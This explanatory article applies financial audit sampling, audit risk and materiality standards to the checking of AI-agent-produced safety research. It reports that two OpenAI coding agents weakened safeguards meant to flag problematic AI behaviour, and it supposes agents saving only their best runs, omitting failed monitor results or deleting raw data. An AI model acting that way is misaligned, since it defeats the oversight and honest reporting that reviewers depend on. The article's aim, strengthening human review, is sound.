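# Audit Sampling and Materiality Applied to AI-Generated Safety Research

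## What auditors check and what AI-run safety research produces

In a financial audit, an accountant who is independent of the company examines the accounts its managers have prepared and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Investors and lenders rely on this opinion because they cannot go through the books themselves. The auditor cannot check every record either, so the profession has developed rules for examining some of the records and drawing a conclusion about the whole. AI safety research now has a similar problem because AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, produce results faster than people can verify them.

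### What an audit promises

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of public companies. *AS 1000*, its standard on auditors' general responsibilities, requires an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the company reported and what it should have reported, and it is material, roughly, if it would change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, so there is still some chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

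The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, lets an auditor accept some uncertainty and leave items unexamined when the time and expense of examining everything outweigh the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, the auditor must examine all of the data, which the board regards as rarely necessary in accounting. It is less clear whether this is equally rare in AI safety, since some safety conclusions guard against very large harms.

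### One sales ledger

A hypothetical company's sales ledger lists 1,000 invoices for the year, totaling $2 million. An auditor wants to know whether the recorded sales are correct. The 1,000 invoices are the *population*, the complete set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. If the ledger shows $5,400 for an order the customer placed at $4,500, the entry contains a $900 misstatement.

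One invoice is for $300,000. An error in it could distort the accounts by itself, so the auditor treats it as a *key item* and examines it separately from the sample. The auditor draws the sample of 50 at random from the other 999 invoices.

Suppose 20 of those 999 invoices are wrong. The chance that the sample of 50 includes none of them is about 35%, and the auditor would then find no errors. This is *sampling risk*, the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than a check of every item would. Increasing the sample to 150 invoices reduces the chance of missing all 20 to about 4%. A sample can also make a sound ledger look bad. The PCAOB treats that mistake as a matter of efficiency because it triggers extra work that ordinarily leads the auditor to the right answer, whereas wrongly accepting a bad ledger triggers no such work.

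*Nonsampling risk* is the chance that an auditor misses an error for a reason that examining more items would not fix. An auditor may examine a faulty invoice and fail to notice that its price differs from the one on the order form. The procedure may also be wrong for the question. If a company shipped goods but never recorded the sale, no sample from the ledger will include that sale, so the auditor has to start from the shipping documents and look for matching ledger entries.

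All of these checks test transactions directly. Auditors also test *controls*, the routine checks that a company builds into its process. If a manager must approve every invoice before it enters the ledger, for example, a direct test compares the invoice with the order and the shipping record. A test of the control looks for the manager's approval and checks whether the approval process works. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* (formerly *Auditing Standard 13*), the standard on responding to risk, treats the two kinds of test separately. Auditors ordinarily test a control when they want to rely on it, and they adjust their direct testing accordingly.

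The two can give different results. An invoice without an approval may still be correct, and the PCAOB expects a given rate of missed approvals to produce a lower rate of misstatements. A manager can also approve a wrong invoice without reading it.

### What the agents do, and how often they succeed

In 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how its researchers use agents, both under the main title *Research acceleration*. In the September account, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it described as a system that works on clearly specified pieces of research under human direction and can manage some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Agents write research code, watch training runs for problems and repair infrastructure. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

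OpenAI's tally of contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January through September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so the rise does not measure what agents contributed. The unit a checker examines, here called a *finding*, is one claim produced by AI-run research that a later decision may rest on, together with the code, data and logs behind it. For example, the claim might be "This monitor catches nine in ten sabotage attempts."

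The second account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), describes how unevenly agents perform. EconoTimes reported that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In a separate estimate by type of task, covering August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the work of writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not be due to better agents alone.

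The remaining 75% of tasks, which agents did not finish alone, may include some that ended well after a person stepped in, but Udinmwen (2026) presented the 75% as a failure rate in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In the six months before its September report, OpenAI found at least one human intervention in over half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours.

Such rates can help show where errors are likely, if they are read with that care. An auditor expects more mistakes in some accounts than in others before examining any invoices, and a checker of AI-run research can expect more in findings that depend on serving code than in findings that depend on run monitoring. The size of the difference depends on what happens to the flawed results. As a crude illustration, assume that every task an agent did not complete unaided yields a flawed result, and that researchers notice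 and discard nine in ten of these. Of 100 monitoring tasks, 79 sound results and about 2 flawed ones remain, an error rate of just under 3%. Of 100 serving tasks, 25 sound results and 7 or 8 flawed ones remain, an error rate of about 23%. The error rate among the remaining results is nearly nine times as high for serving as for monitoring, although the failure rate is less than four times as high.

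The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A further weakness is that, for the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may be the tasks where an error would go unnoticed.

### Why checking is scarce

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day for October. Runtime is a poor measure of quality, but somebody has to review the output, and the number of people has not grown sixfold.

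The best data on human attention come from open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI in the first quarter of 2024 with those in the quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Yet among changes with no detected AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed at roughly 80%. An auditor who checked those changes only for a reviewer's sign-off would have found almost no difference, even though reviewers seem to have been reading the code less closely. Comments are a proxy for attention, and open-source projects differ from the private research inside a leading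 laboratory. Still, Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

AI-generated mathematics shows, on a small scale, the burden of checking such research. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs in the collection came with formal versions that a computer can check, which a claim about how well a monitor catches sabotage usually lacks.

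### Four depths of checking

"Checked" can mean several different things. Suppose an agent reports that a monitor (a second model that reads another agent's actions) flagged 460 of 500 sabotage attempts, or 92%.

An **automated check** takes less effort than any other examination. A script confirms that the code runs, that the log files exist and that the figure of 460 out of 500 appears in them. An AI reviewer may also read the code for known kinds of bug. A laboratory can run this check on every finding. It reveals broken code, missing files and numbers that do not match their source, but not whether the 500 attempts were sabotage in a meaningful sense, unless someone wrote a test for that. An automated check that runs on everything is also a control, so it needs testing too. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic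 AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

In a **spot check**, a reader briefly examines the finding using the producer's own code, logs and main numbers. Someone who reads 20 of the 500 logs might notice that the "saboteur" crashed in several of them, or that the monitor's instructions revealed which runs were sabotaged. Either error changes what the result means, and a reader with some experience can catch it in an hour. But the reader sees only what the producer kept. If the agent ran the experiment six times and saved only the best run, the logs of that run look fine. The reader also misses any flaw that appears only in the 480 unread logs.

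A **rerun of the producer's code** executes the same program again, on the same data or with fresh random choices. It can show that 92% was a lucky draw, or that the result depended on a manual step nobody wrote down. It does not catch mistakes in the program. If the monitor's instructions contain the answers, the second run will also give 92%, and the agreement will be falsely reassuring. A rerun and a spot check can each catch errors that the other misses, and a rerun may need less thought than a spot check even when it takes more computing.

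**Independent replication** is a fresh test of the claim by a party that does not reuse the producer's code or analysis. The replicator writes new sabotage tasks, builds a new test program and decides separately what counts as a catch. Bugs in the original code don't carry over, and a monitor that worked only on the original 500 tasks will do worse on the new ones. Replication often takes as much work as the original research, and the result can be hard to interpret. If the replicator gets 70%, the cause may be a bug in the first experiment, a bug in the second or a real difference between the two sets of tasks. If both parties used the same AI model to score the attempts, its scoring errors can lead them to the same wrong result.

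Independent replication is scarce in AI-run safety research, so an auditor would ask which findings should be replicated and which need only a spot check.

### Has any laboratory adopted this?

Applying audit sampling to AI-produced findings is a proposal. There is no public record of a laboratory adopting it, but this is weak evidence that none has, because laboratories publish little about their internal review. They do check AI-run research in other ways, and a later section covers Anthropic's check of 1,601 methods produced by AI researchers.

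The nearest published scheme is what Bodkin and colleagues call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor selects a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, any release that depends on the work stops until they can. Much as financial auditors do, the auditor selects some pieces because they are important or show warning signs, and others at random so that the results can be compared over time. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of all pieces would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

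These audits, however, test whether people understand the work, and a team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still have a false result. The scheme is also untried. The paper proposing it lists the lack of real-world experience among its limitations and calls for a pilot at a leading laboratory. One precondition may soon be met, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access.

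Research findings also lack the amounts that let an auditor see which invoices in a ledger are large. Anyone who wants to sample findings as auditors sample invoices has to use another measure of size, such as the share of a safety conclusion that rests on each finding. Unlike an invoice amount, that share is a matter of judgement.

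## How the US auditing standard turns risk into depth of testing

Early in the twentieth century, many audits still covered every transaction of the period. As American companies grew too large for that, auditors began to test selected items, but for decades they had no agreed way to decide how many. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, describes this history. In 1955 the institute published the test plans that several accountants had drawn up for the same case, and found no clear pattern in how much each wanted to examine.

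The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which descends from a standard the institute issued in 1981, still gives the auditor a sequence of decisions rather than a list of required sample sizes. The auditor decides what the test is for and which items it covers, sets aside the items too important to sample, may sort the rest into groups, and decides how many to draw. After testing the sample, the auditor projects the errors onto the untested items and considers whether the plan still makes sense.

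A test counts as sampling only if it is meant to support a conclusion about the whole population. An auditor who reads three invoices to learn how a billing system works is not sampling, and neither is a researcher who opens three of an agent's logs out of curiosity.

### Choosing the population

An auditor who suspects a company of inventing sales can sample the sales ledger, but one who suspects it of hiding debts cannot rely on its list of what it owes suppliers, because the hidden debts would not be on it. The PCAOB suggests instead sampling the payments that the company made after the year ended. The auditor works out which of the sampled payments settled debts that already existed at year-end, and checks whether the company had recorded those debts.

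AI-run research has the same gap wherever agents report some results and leave out others. Suppose an agent tries 40 ineffective variants of a training method and runs a separate statistical test on each. If each test has a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one variant appears to work is about 87%. If the agent writes up only that variant, a checker who samples from the written-up findings would probably pass it, because the code runs, the logs match and the statistics are correct. The other 39 results appear only in a source that covers every attempt, such as the computing cluster's record of submitted jobs. A checker could sample jobs from that record and trace each one to a report or to a note that it led to nothing. This works only if the agents cannot edit the record.

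### Taking out the key items

The AICPA guide describes a company that added $2 million of buildings and equipment in a year. Five additions, all part of a plant expansion, account for $1.6 million, and 400 small ones account for the other $400,000. The auditor examines the five large additions in full, which covers 80% of the money. According to the guide, the decision to sample the other 400 depends on the risk of a material error in the remaining $400,000, regardless of how much the auditor has already examined. The auditor might leave the small additions untested if the company's controls are reliable, the ledger shows nothing unusual and the total looks plausible, or if no error among them could matter. Otherwise the auditor needs to test some of them.

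Auditors can have reasons other than size to examine an item for certain. In another of the guide's examples, 20 products make up 25% of an inventory's value, and easily damaged goods make up another 10%. The auditor might examine both groups in full and sample the remaining 65%.

The PCAOB lets auditors judge which items are key, and gives the example of an item in which an error could by itself reach the *tolerable misstatement*, the most error the auditor will accept in one population. Auditors derive this figure from materiality. Among safety findings, a claim that could by itself determine whether a laboratory releases a model would be a key item. A less important claim might also qualify if it depends on a kind of code that agents often get wrong.

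The auditor can then divide the remaining items into groups with similar characteristics, such as amount or the controls that apply to them, and sample each group separately. This can reduce the total number of items to test. A laboratory might separate findings that went through an automated code review from those that did not.

### The audit risk model

The size of the sample depends on the tolerable misstatement, on how many errors the auditor expects and on how much risk of wrongly accepting a bad population the auditor can allow. An appendix to *AS 2315* relates that last quantity to the rest of the audit:

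AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

- AR, audit risk, is the chance that a population contains more error than the tolerable misstatement and that the auditor has still not detected it after all the planned work.
- IR, inherent risk, is how prone the population is to that much error if the company had no controls at all.
- CR, control risk, is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such an error. If the auditor believes they would do so about half the time, CR is 50%.
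- AP is the chance that the auditor's other tests also miss it. These are mainly analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's or with the budget.
- TD is the chance that the detailed test of individual items misses it too.

The auditor chooses AR, estimates IR, CR and AP, and solves for TD:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In the PCAOB's example, the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. Control risk is 50%, and the risk that the other tests miss a material error is 30%. TD is then 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.50 × 0.30), or 33%. The detailed test can have a one-in-three chance of missing a material error because the controls and the other tests would probably have caught it already.

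A one-in-three risk would be far too high if the sample were the only evidence. The board therefore warns that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, where several related tests support one conclusion. Audit risk levels may not suit other fields either. A laboratory that checks its findings only with a sample has no basis for a TD of 33%. With IR, CR and AP all at 100%, the formula gives a TD of 5%.

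In research, the counterpart of an analytical procedure would be comparing a result with related ones. If earlier monitors caught about 70% of sabotage attempts and a similar new one apparently catches 92%, the jump is a reason to look more closely, even before anyone reads the logs.

### From a risk to a number of items

*AS 2315* shows the arithmetic relating risk to sample size in a simple example, but it has no formula for converting one into the other. In the example, an auditor tests a control, such as a manager's approval of each invoice, and can tolerate its absence on up to 5% of invoices. If the auditor examines 60 invoices and finds the approval on every one, the PCAOB accepts this as adequate evidence that the true rate of missing approvals is no higher than 5%.

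To see why, suppose that exactly 5% of the invoices lack approval. Each invoice drawn then has a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 60 are fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, which is about 4.6%. If the true rate is higher than 5%, a clean sample is even less likely. An auditor who accepts populations only after 60 clean items will therefore accept one that is over the limit less than 5% of the time. In general, the smallest sufficient sample with no errors is

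n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − tolerable rate), rounded up

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 5% risk and a 5% tolerable rate, this gives 59. With a tolerable rate of 10%, which the board considers reasonable when the auditor has other evidence as well, 29 items are enough.

If the auditor finds two missing approvals in a sample of 60, the rate is 3.3%, which is below the 5% limit, but the board says the auditor may still conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer missing approvals about 42% of the time, so finding two is weak evidence that the rate is below 5%. The board does not say what to conclude from a single missing approval, but the chance of finding one or fewer at a true rate of 5% is 19%, which is also well above 5%.

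An auditor who expects one error can plan a larger sample from the start. A sample of 93 with at most one error gives the same 5% risk as 59 with none. Starting with 60 and adding another 33 only after an error turns up is riskier, because a bad population has two chances to pass. If the true error rate is 5%, this approach accepts the population about 7.3% of the time. A research team that keeps adding findings to a failed spot check until the rate looks acceptable has the same problem, and the risk can be much higher if there is no limit on the additions.

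Population size hardly matters unless the population is very small. If 50 of 1,000 items are wrong, a sample of 60 misses them all about 4.2% of the time. If 5,000 of 100,000 are wrong, the chance is 4.6%. This helps anyone checking a rapidly growing body of AI-run research, because 60 clean findings support almost the same conclusion about 100,000 findings as about 1,000. But that conclusion is about the error rate, and a laboratory that could tolerate 50 flawed findings may not be able to tolerate 5,000. To show that 100,000 findings contain fewer than 50 flawed ones, it would need a sample of about 5,800, all clean.

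### How trust in other checks shrinks the sample

The PCAOB's appendix includes a table of TD for different values of control risk and AP, with audit risk at 5% and inherent risk at 100%. The version below adds a sample size in brackets after each of the board's percentages. The board's percentages leave off the decimals. Each sample size is the smallest error-free sample that meets the risk if the auditor treats each item as either right or wrong and tolerates an error rate of 5%. Real tests of accounts measure errors in money, so the sizes are only illustrative.

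| Control risk (CR) | AP = 10% | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | may not need a sample | may not need a sample | may not need a sample | 50% (14 items) |
| 30% | may not need a sample | 55% (12) | 33% (22) | 16% (35) |
| 50% | may not need a sample | 33% (22) | 20% (32) | 10% (45) |
| 100% | 50% (14) | 16% (35) | 10% (45) | 5% (59) |

An auditor who relies only on the sample examines 59 items. If the auditor believes that the controls would catch a material error half the time, the sample falls to 45 items, and if the auditor believes the same of the other tests too, it falls to 32. Halving CR or AP removes 13 or 14 items each time.

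The AICPA guide shows how an auditor can use the same reasoning to decide whether an extra test is worth doing. With control risk at 30% and the risk for analytical procedures at 80%, TD is 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.80), or 21%. If one more analytical procedure lowers the 80% to 60%, TD rises to about 28%. Under the table's assumptions, the sample falls from 31 items to 25, and the auditor has to judge whether that procedure costs less than examining six more items.

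Laboratories should be most careful with the upper left of the table. Suppose a laboratory believes that its automated code review would miss a material level of error one time in ten, and that a second AI reviewer would miss half of what remained. The product is already 5%, so by this model people might not need to examine any findings. That conclusion would rest entirely on two estimates. The PCAOB builds in some caution by assuming that no control is completely effective, and the lowest control risk in its table is 10%.

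Even after a control passes its test, the auditor must set CR by judgment. In the guide's example, an auditor samples three controls, accepting a 10% risk for each that the sample makes the control look more reliable than it is. The auditor then judges that the three together deserve moderate reliance and sets CR at 40%. This is the risk that material errors get past the controls, whereas the 10% is the risk of overestimating how consistently employees carry them out. A laboratory could likewise establish from 60 clean records that its code review ran on nearly every finding, and still know little about which errors the review catches.

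### Objections to the model

Auditors have no direct way to measure the factors, so the AICPA guide suggests ranges for turning their impressions into numbers. The ranges overlap. If the controls deserve substantial reliance, the suggested control risk is 10% to 30%. For moderate reliance it is 20% to 70%, and for little or none it is 60% to 100%. Two auditors could therefore agree that a company's controls deserve moderate reliance, but one could set control risk at 20% and the other at 70%. With the 80% for analytical procedures from the example above, the first gets a TD of 31% and needs to test 23 items, while the second gets 9% and needs to test 48.

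The guide describes the result as only a general indication of a suitable level of risk. The PCAOB states that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" that may affect the risks, but adds that some auditors find it useful for planning. This is a fair defence of using the model to compare plans, but it also means that a laboratory cannot present a sample size as objective just because the formula produced it.

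A second objection is that multiplying the factors suggests they are independent. Messier and Austen (2000) explain in *Research Summary 2* that critics argue the real factors depend on each other, and that ignoring this can bias the estimate of audit risk. The definitions partly answer this criticism because AP, for instance, is the chance that the other tests miss an error *given that* the controls have already missed it. If the auditor estimates every factor in this conditional way, multiplication is correct whether or not the checks are related. The result can still be biased if people estimate each check separately and multiply anyway.

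Suppose a material level of error gets past a laboratory's automated review 30% of the time and past a second AI reviewer 50% of the time. If the two fail independently, it gets past both 15% of the time, and the formula allows a TD of 33%, or 22 items in the simplified calculation above. Now suppose the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses, perhaps because both use the same model. The error then gets past both 30% of the time, so the correct TD is 17%, which requires 35 items. A laboratory that examined only 22 would have an audit risk of about 10%, twice what it intended.

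In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Richard Dusenbury, Jane Reimers and Stephen Wheeler describe two firms with identical controls, one of which is in a riskier situation and makes more serious errors. An auditor who looks only at the controls will assign both firms the same control risk. It should be higher at the riskier firm, because the same controls are more likely to let a material error through there. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it measured how well a code reviewer does on easy tasks and applied the result to hard ones.

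There is some evidence that auditors allow for the connection. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler found that auditors based later risk ratings on earlier ones, as the model requires. Messier and Austen had 124 senior auditors and managers rate inherent and control risk in eight cases, which varied in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The two ratings were positively correlated, but this does not show that the auditors adjusted them by the right amount.

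Auditors may not assess inherent risk and control risk separately in practice. Inherent risk is supposed to describe a company without controls, but the survey and interviews in *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?* suggest that practising auditors assume some working controls when they rate it. If so, they may count the controls twice, first in a lower IR and again in a lower CR, and test too small a sample. They may also raise their overall rating when they find weak controls, which would make the sample larger. A laboratory could easily count its review twice too, because its record of past errors in agents' findings probably comes from findings that had already passed some review, and so reflects the review as well as the agents.

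In the model, AR is the chance, before the work begins, that a population is bad *and* passes every check. A reader is more likely to want the chance that a population is bad given that it has passed. Suppose half of all populations are bad and the checks together miss one bad population in ten. AR is then 5%. Of 100 populations, 5 bad ones pass along with the 50 good ones (assuming no false alarms), so about 9% of those that pass are bad.

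### The error that nobody recognises

Every calculation so far assumes that checkers notice every fault in the items they examine. The PCAOB says so in a footnote to its appendix, treating nonsampling risk as negligible because of audit firms' quality controls. The AICPA guide makes the same assumption and adds that no sampling method can measure this risk. If a checker misses half of the flaws in the findings examined, a population with 10% flawed findings gives the same results as one with 5% and a perfect checker, so 60 apparently clean findings support a limit of about 10%.

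The board defends the assumption by saying that planning, supervision and the proper conduct of audits can make the risk negligible. It says this in paragraph .11 of *AS 2315*, an amended version of which takes effect on December 15, 2026. The amendment (PCAOB, 2024) removes a reference to an older standard on firms' quality control, because the board is withdrawing that standard, but doesn't change the sampling procedure. It is part of a larger package built around a new quality control standard, QC 1000, which the PCAOB (2025) postponed by a year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave the new standard its final approval in November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

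Audit firms have had decades to develop such supervision and training. Reviewers of AI-run research have had much less time, so they have a weaker case for treating the risk as negligible.

### Drawing the items and testing them

Every item in the population needs some chance of selection. The PCAOB accepts ordinary random samples, random samples within groups, and systematic samples, such as every hundredth item from a random starting point. It also accepts methods that give larger items a higher chance of selection, such as monetary unit sampling. Auditors may pick items by hand if they do so without conscious bias, but they then cannot use probability theory to measure the sampling risk. For tests of controls, the AICPA guide advises against testing invoice approvals only on large invoices, because a manager is supposed to approve small ones too.

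The auditor then applies the planned test to each selected item, but sometimes cannot because a document is missing. In a test of a control, the PCAOB ordinarily has the auditor count such an item as a failure of the control. In a test of amounts, the item needs no further work if treating it as wrong would not change the auditor's conclusion. If treating it as wrong would make the population appear to contain a material error, the auditor should consider other ways to get the evidence. In a test of amounts, the auditor also has to ask why the document is missing, since the reason may cast doubt on management's honesty.

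This rule matters for research because missing logs are an easy excuse. Suppose a checker samples 60 findings, confirms that 58 are sound and cannot examine the other two because the agent deleted the raw data. The sample looks clean if the checker drops those two, but counting them as errors gives two errors in 60, which no longer supports a 5% limit. Replacing them with other findings would be no better, because the sample would then favour findings with complete records, which may well have fewer errors. Counting them as errors also gives whoever runs the agents a reason to keep the data.

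### Projecting the errors and reconsidering the plan

An auditor uses the errors in a sample to estimate the errors in the items not examined. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor selects every twentieth item from a population of 1,000 and finds that these 50 items are overstated by $3,000 in total. The sample is one twentieth of the population, so the auditor divides $3,000 by 0.05 and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population. Correcting the $3,000 would leave an estimated $57,000 of error in the other 950 items.

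The board allows other methods of projection, and the choice of method can change the result. Suppose the 50 items have a recorded value of $40,000 and the whole population has a recorded value of $1 million. The errors are 7.5% of the sample's recorded value, which projects to $75,000 for the population. The two projections differ because the sampled items are smaller than average. Someone checking research findings must likewise choose whether to count flawed findings equally or weight them by importance.

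The auditor adds errors in key items to the total at their actual size, because they have examined all of those items. If they sampled several groups, they project the error in each one separately. They then compare the total with the tolerable misstatement, allowing for sampling risk. For an account of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the PCAOB regards a projected error of $10,000 as reasonably reassuring. A projection close to $50,000 would not be, because the true error could easily exceed the tolerable amount. If one of 50 sampled invoices, for $1,500, has no supporting records and the auditor treats all of it as error, the projection rises from $10,000 to $40,000, leaving only $10,000 to allow for sampling risk.

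The auditor also has to consider what caused each misstatement. If the $3,000 came from one mistyped invoice, the projection still applies, because other invoices may contain typing mistakes too. If it came from 12 invoices that used an outdated price list, the auditor can look for every other invoice that used the list, and may learn more from that than from the projection. The PCAOB asks auditors to distinguish between a wrong principle and a wrong application of a correct one, between misunderstanding and carelessness, and above all between error and fraud. Fraud ordinarily calls for a wider investigation, even when the amount is small, because a person who falsified one invoice may also have falsified the records that support others.

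For the same reason, a checker should not record two flawed findings as equivalent just because each changes a result by two percentage points. If an agent miscopied a number, the checker can correct it and count one error. But if the agent left out the runs in which the monitor failed, the checker has reason to doubt its other findings, including those that passed.

Finally, the auditor reconsiders the estimates that set the sample size. If the auditor assumed that billing controls worked well, but customers dispute many of the amounts they supposedly owe, the estimate of control risk was probably too low. The PCAOB expects the auditor to revise it and to reconsider any other test that relied on it, such as the tests of sales and cash receipts. The auditor then adds the projected errors from every sample to the known errors from all other tests. Errors in one account can therefore fall within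 that account's limit and still contribute to a material error in the financial statements as a whole.

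## How auditors decide which errors matter

Before an auditor can set a tolerable misstatement for one account, someone has to decide how large an error in the accounts as a whole would matter to the people who rely on them. By the 1990s, some American companies and auditors were using a rule of thumb that an error was immaterial if it changed a figure by less than 5%, unless it involved something egregious, such as senior managers taking company money.

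Managers who knew about this habit could exploit it. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then defended them as too small to matter, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. He asked the SEC's staff for guidance, and they issued *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* in 1999. The bulletin explains how the staff interpret the disclosure laws, but it is not a formal rule.

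### A 4% error

The staff did not object to using 5% as a first step in judging whether errors are material, but they said that exclusive reliance on any such threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". In their example, a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4% and its earnings per share by two cents. The managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no single item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff said that nobody may assume this from the percentage alone.

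The figures in the case imply true earnings of about 50 cents a share. If analysts had forecast 51 cents, the extra two cents would make the company appear to have beaten a forecast it had missed.

The staff relied on a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) instead of a percentage. TSC's board had asked shareholders to approve a sale of the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC. A shareholder sued because the document sent out before the vote omitted several facts. The court held that an omission is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would have considered the missing fact important in deciding how to vote. An omission can be material even if the fact would not have changed the shareholder's vote, as long as it would have actually mattered in the shareholder's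 deliberations.

The court rejected a looser test, under which a fact is material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. It reasoned that this test would lead managers afraid of lawsuits to bury shareholders in trivial information.

One of the disputed omissions shows how hard it is to judge materiality from a number alone. TSC's shareholders received part of their payment in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrants traded at $5.25, but an investment bank that had judged the offer fair valued them at about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the premium was still 14% at the share prices of early October, when the companies had set the terms. It left whether the difference was material to be decided at trial.

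### Small errors that can be material

The SEC staff listed nine considerations that may make a small error material. Several apply when the error moves a company across a threshold. An error of $60,000 is tiny for a company with $40 million in sales, but it can turn a $10,000 loss into a reported profit of $50,000. An error can also hide a missed forecast, make a company appear to comply with a regulation or the terms of a bank loan, or raise profit just enough for managers to collect a bonus. Other considerations apply when the error conceals a change in a trend or an unlawful transaction. An error in a small division may matter more if management has described it as important to the company's future.

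The staff also asked how precisely the item could be measured. A company can usually work out what it owes suppliers quite accurately, but the cost of a pending lawsuit is closer to a guess. A difference that would be trivial in the lawsuit estimate may therefore be material in the supplier debts.

The staff treat intent as evidence that an error is material, although intent alone does not make it so. A manager who deliberately overstates profit by 2% presumably expects investors to care about the difference. Deliberate errors can also be unlawful even when immaterial, because US law separately requires companies to keep reasonably accurate books. The staff do not expect companies to spend heavily on correcting small accidental errors, but they see little excuse for leaving a known error uncorrected when the fix is cheap.

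### From profit to one account

An auditor cannot use these considerations to decide how many invoices to examine. *AS 2105*, the materiality standard in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, therefore requires the auditor to express materiality for the accounts as a whole as a specified amount. The board concedes that it is ordinarily impractical to design tests for errors that would be material only because of their nature. Auditors use the specified amount to plan the audit and apply the SEC's considerations mostly when judging the errors they find.

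Auditors outside the United States often follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010) describes taking a percentage of a benchmark as a starting point. Its examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation, but auditors may use higher or lower percentages.

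For a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $4 million, overall materiality at 5% of profit is $200,000. If a warehouse fire had reduced that year's profit to $1 million, the same percentage would give only $50,000. In such a case, the IAASB lets the auditor use a more normal profit figure. Both boards also require lower amounts for items where readers would care about smaller errors. For directors' pay, the auditor might choose $20,000.

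The auditor sets the tolerable misstatement for each account below the overall materiality of $200,000, because several smaller errors may add up to more than that and the tests will not find every error. (The IAASB calls this lower limit performance materiality.) Neither standard prescribes a fraction. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers checking sustainability reports, gives the example of 65% of materiality for a company with multiple locations and a history of errors, and 85% for one with few locations and no such history. At 65%, the manufacturer's tolerable misstatement is $130,000.

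According to the manufacturer's ledger, customers owe it $2.6 million. The $130,000 tolerable misstatement is 5% of that, and for a 5% tolerable rate the simplified formula in the previous section gives a sample of 59 items, all free of error. If the $4 million profit was preliminary and the final figure is $2 million, materiality falls to $100,000 and the tolerable misstatement to $65,000. That is 2.5% of what customers owe, so the sample grows to 119 items. Both boards require the auditor to revise the limits and reconsider the tests when new information shows that smaller errors would matter.

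### Adding up what remains

During the work, the auditor keeps a list of errors. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), the standard on evaluating audit results, allows the auditor to leave out errors that are "clearly trivial", but the cut-off has to be low enough that the omitted errors could not matter even when added together. If the manufacturer's auditor set the cut-off at $8,000, they could leave out 30 errors of $7,000 each, a total of $210,000.

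Suppose the manufacturer's list contains these errors, all of which overstate profit:

| Account | Error | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Money owed by customers | $90,000 | $30,000 found in invoices, $60,000 projected onto untested ones |
| Inventory | $70,000 | Projected from a sample |
| Future warranty repairs | $50,000 | The company recorded $250,000; reasonable estimates run from $300,000 to $400,000 |
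| **Total** | **$210,000** | |

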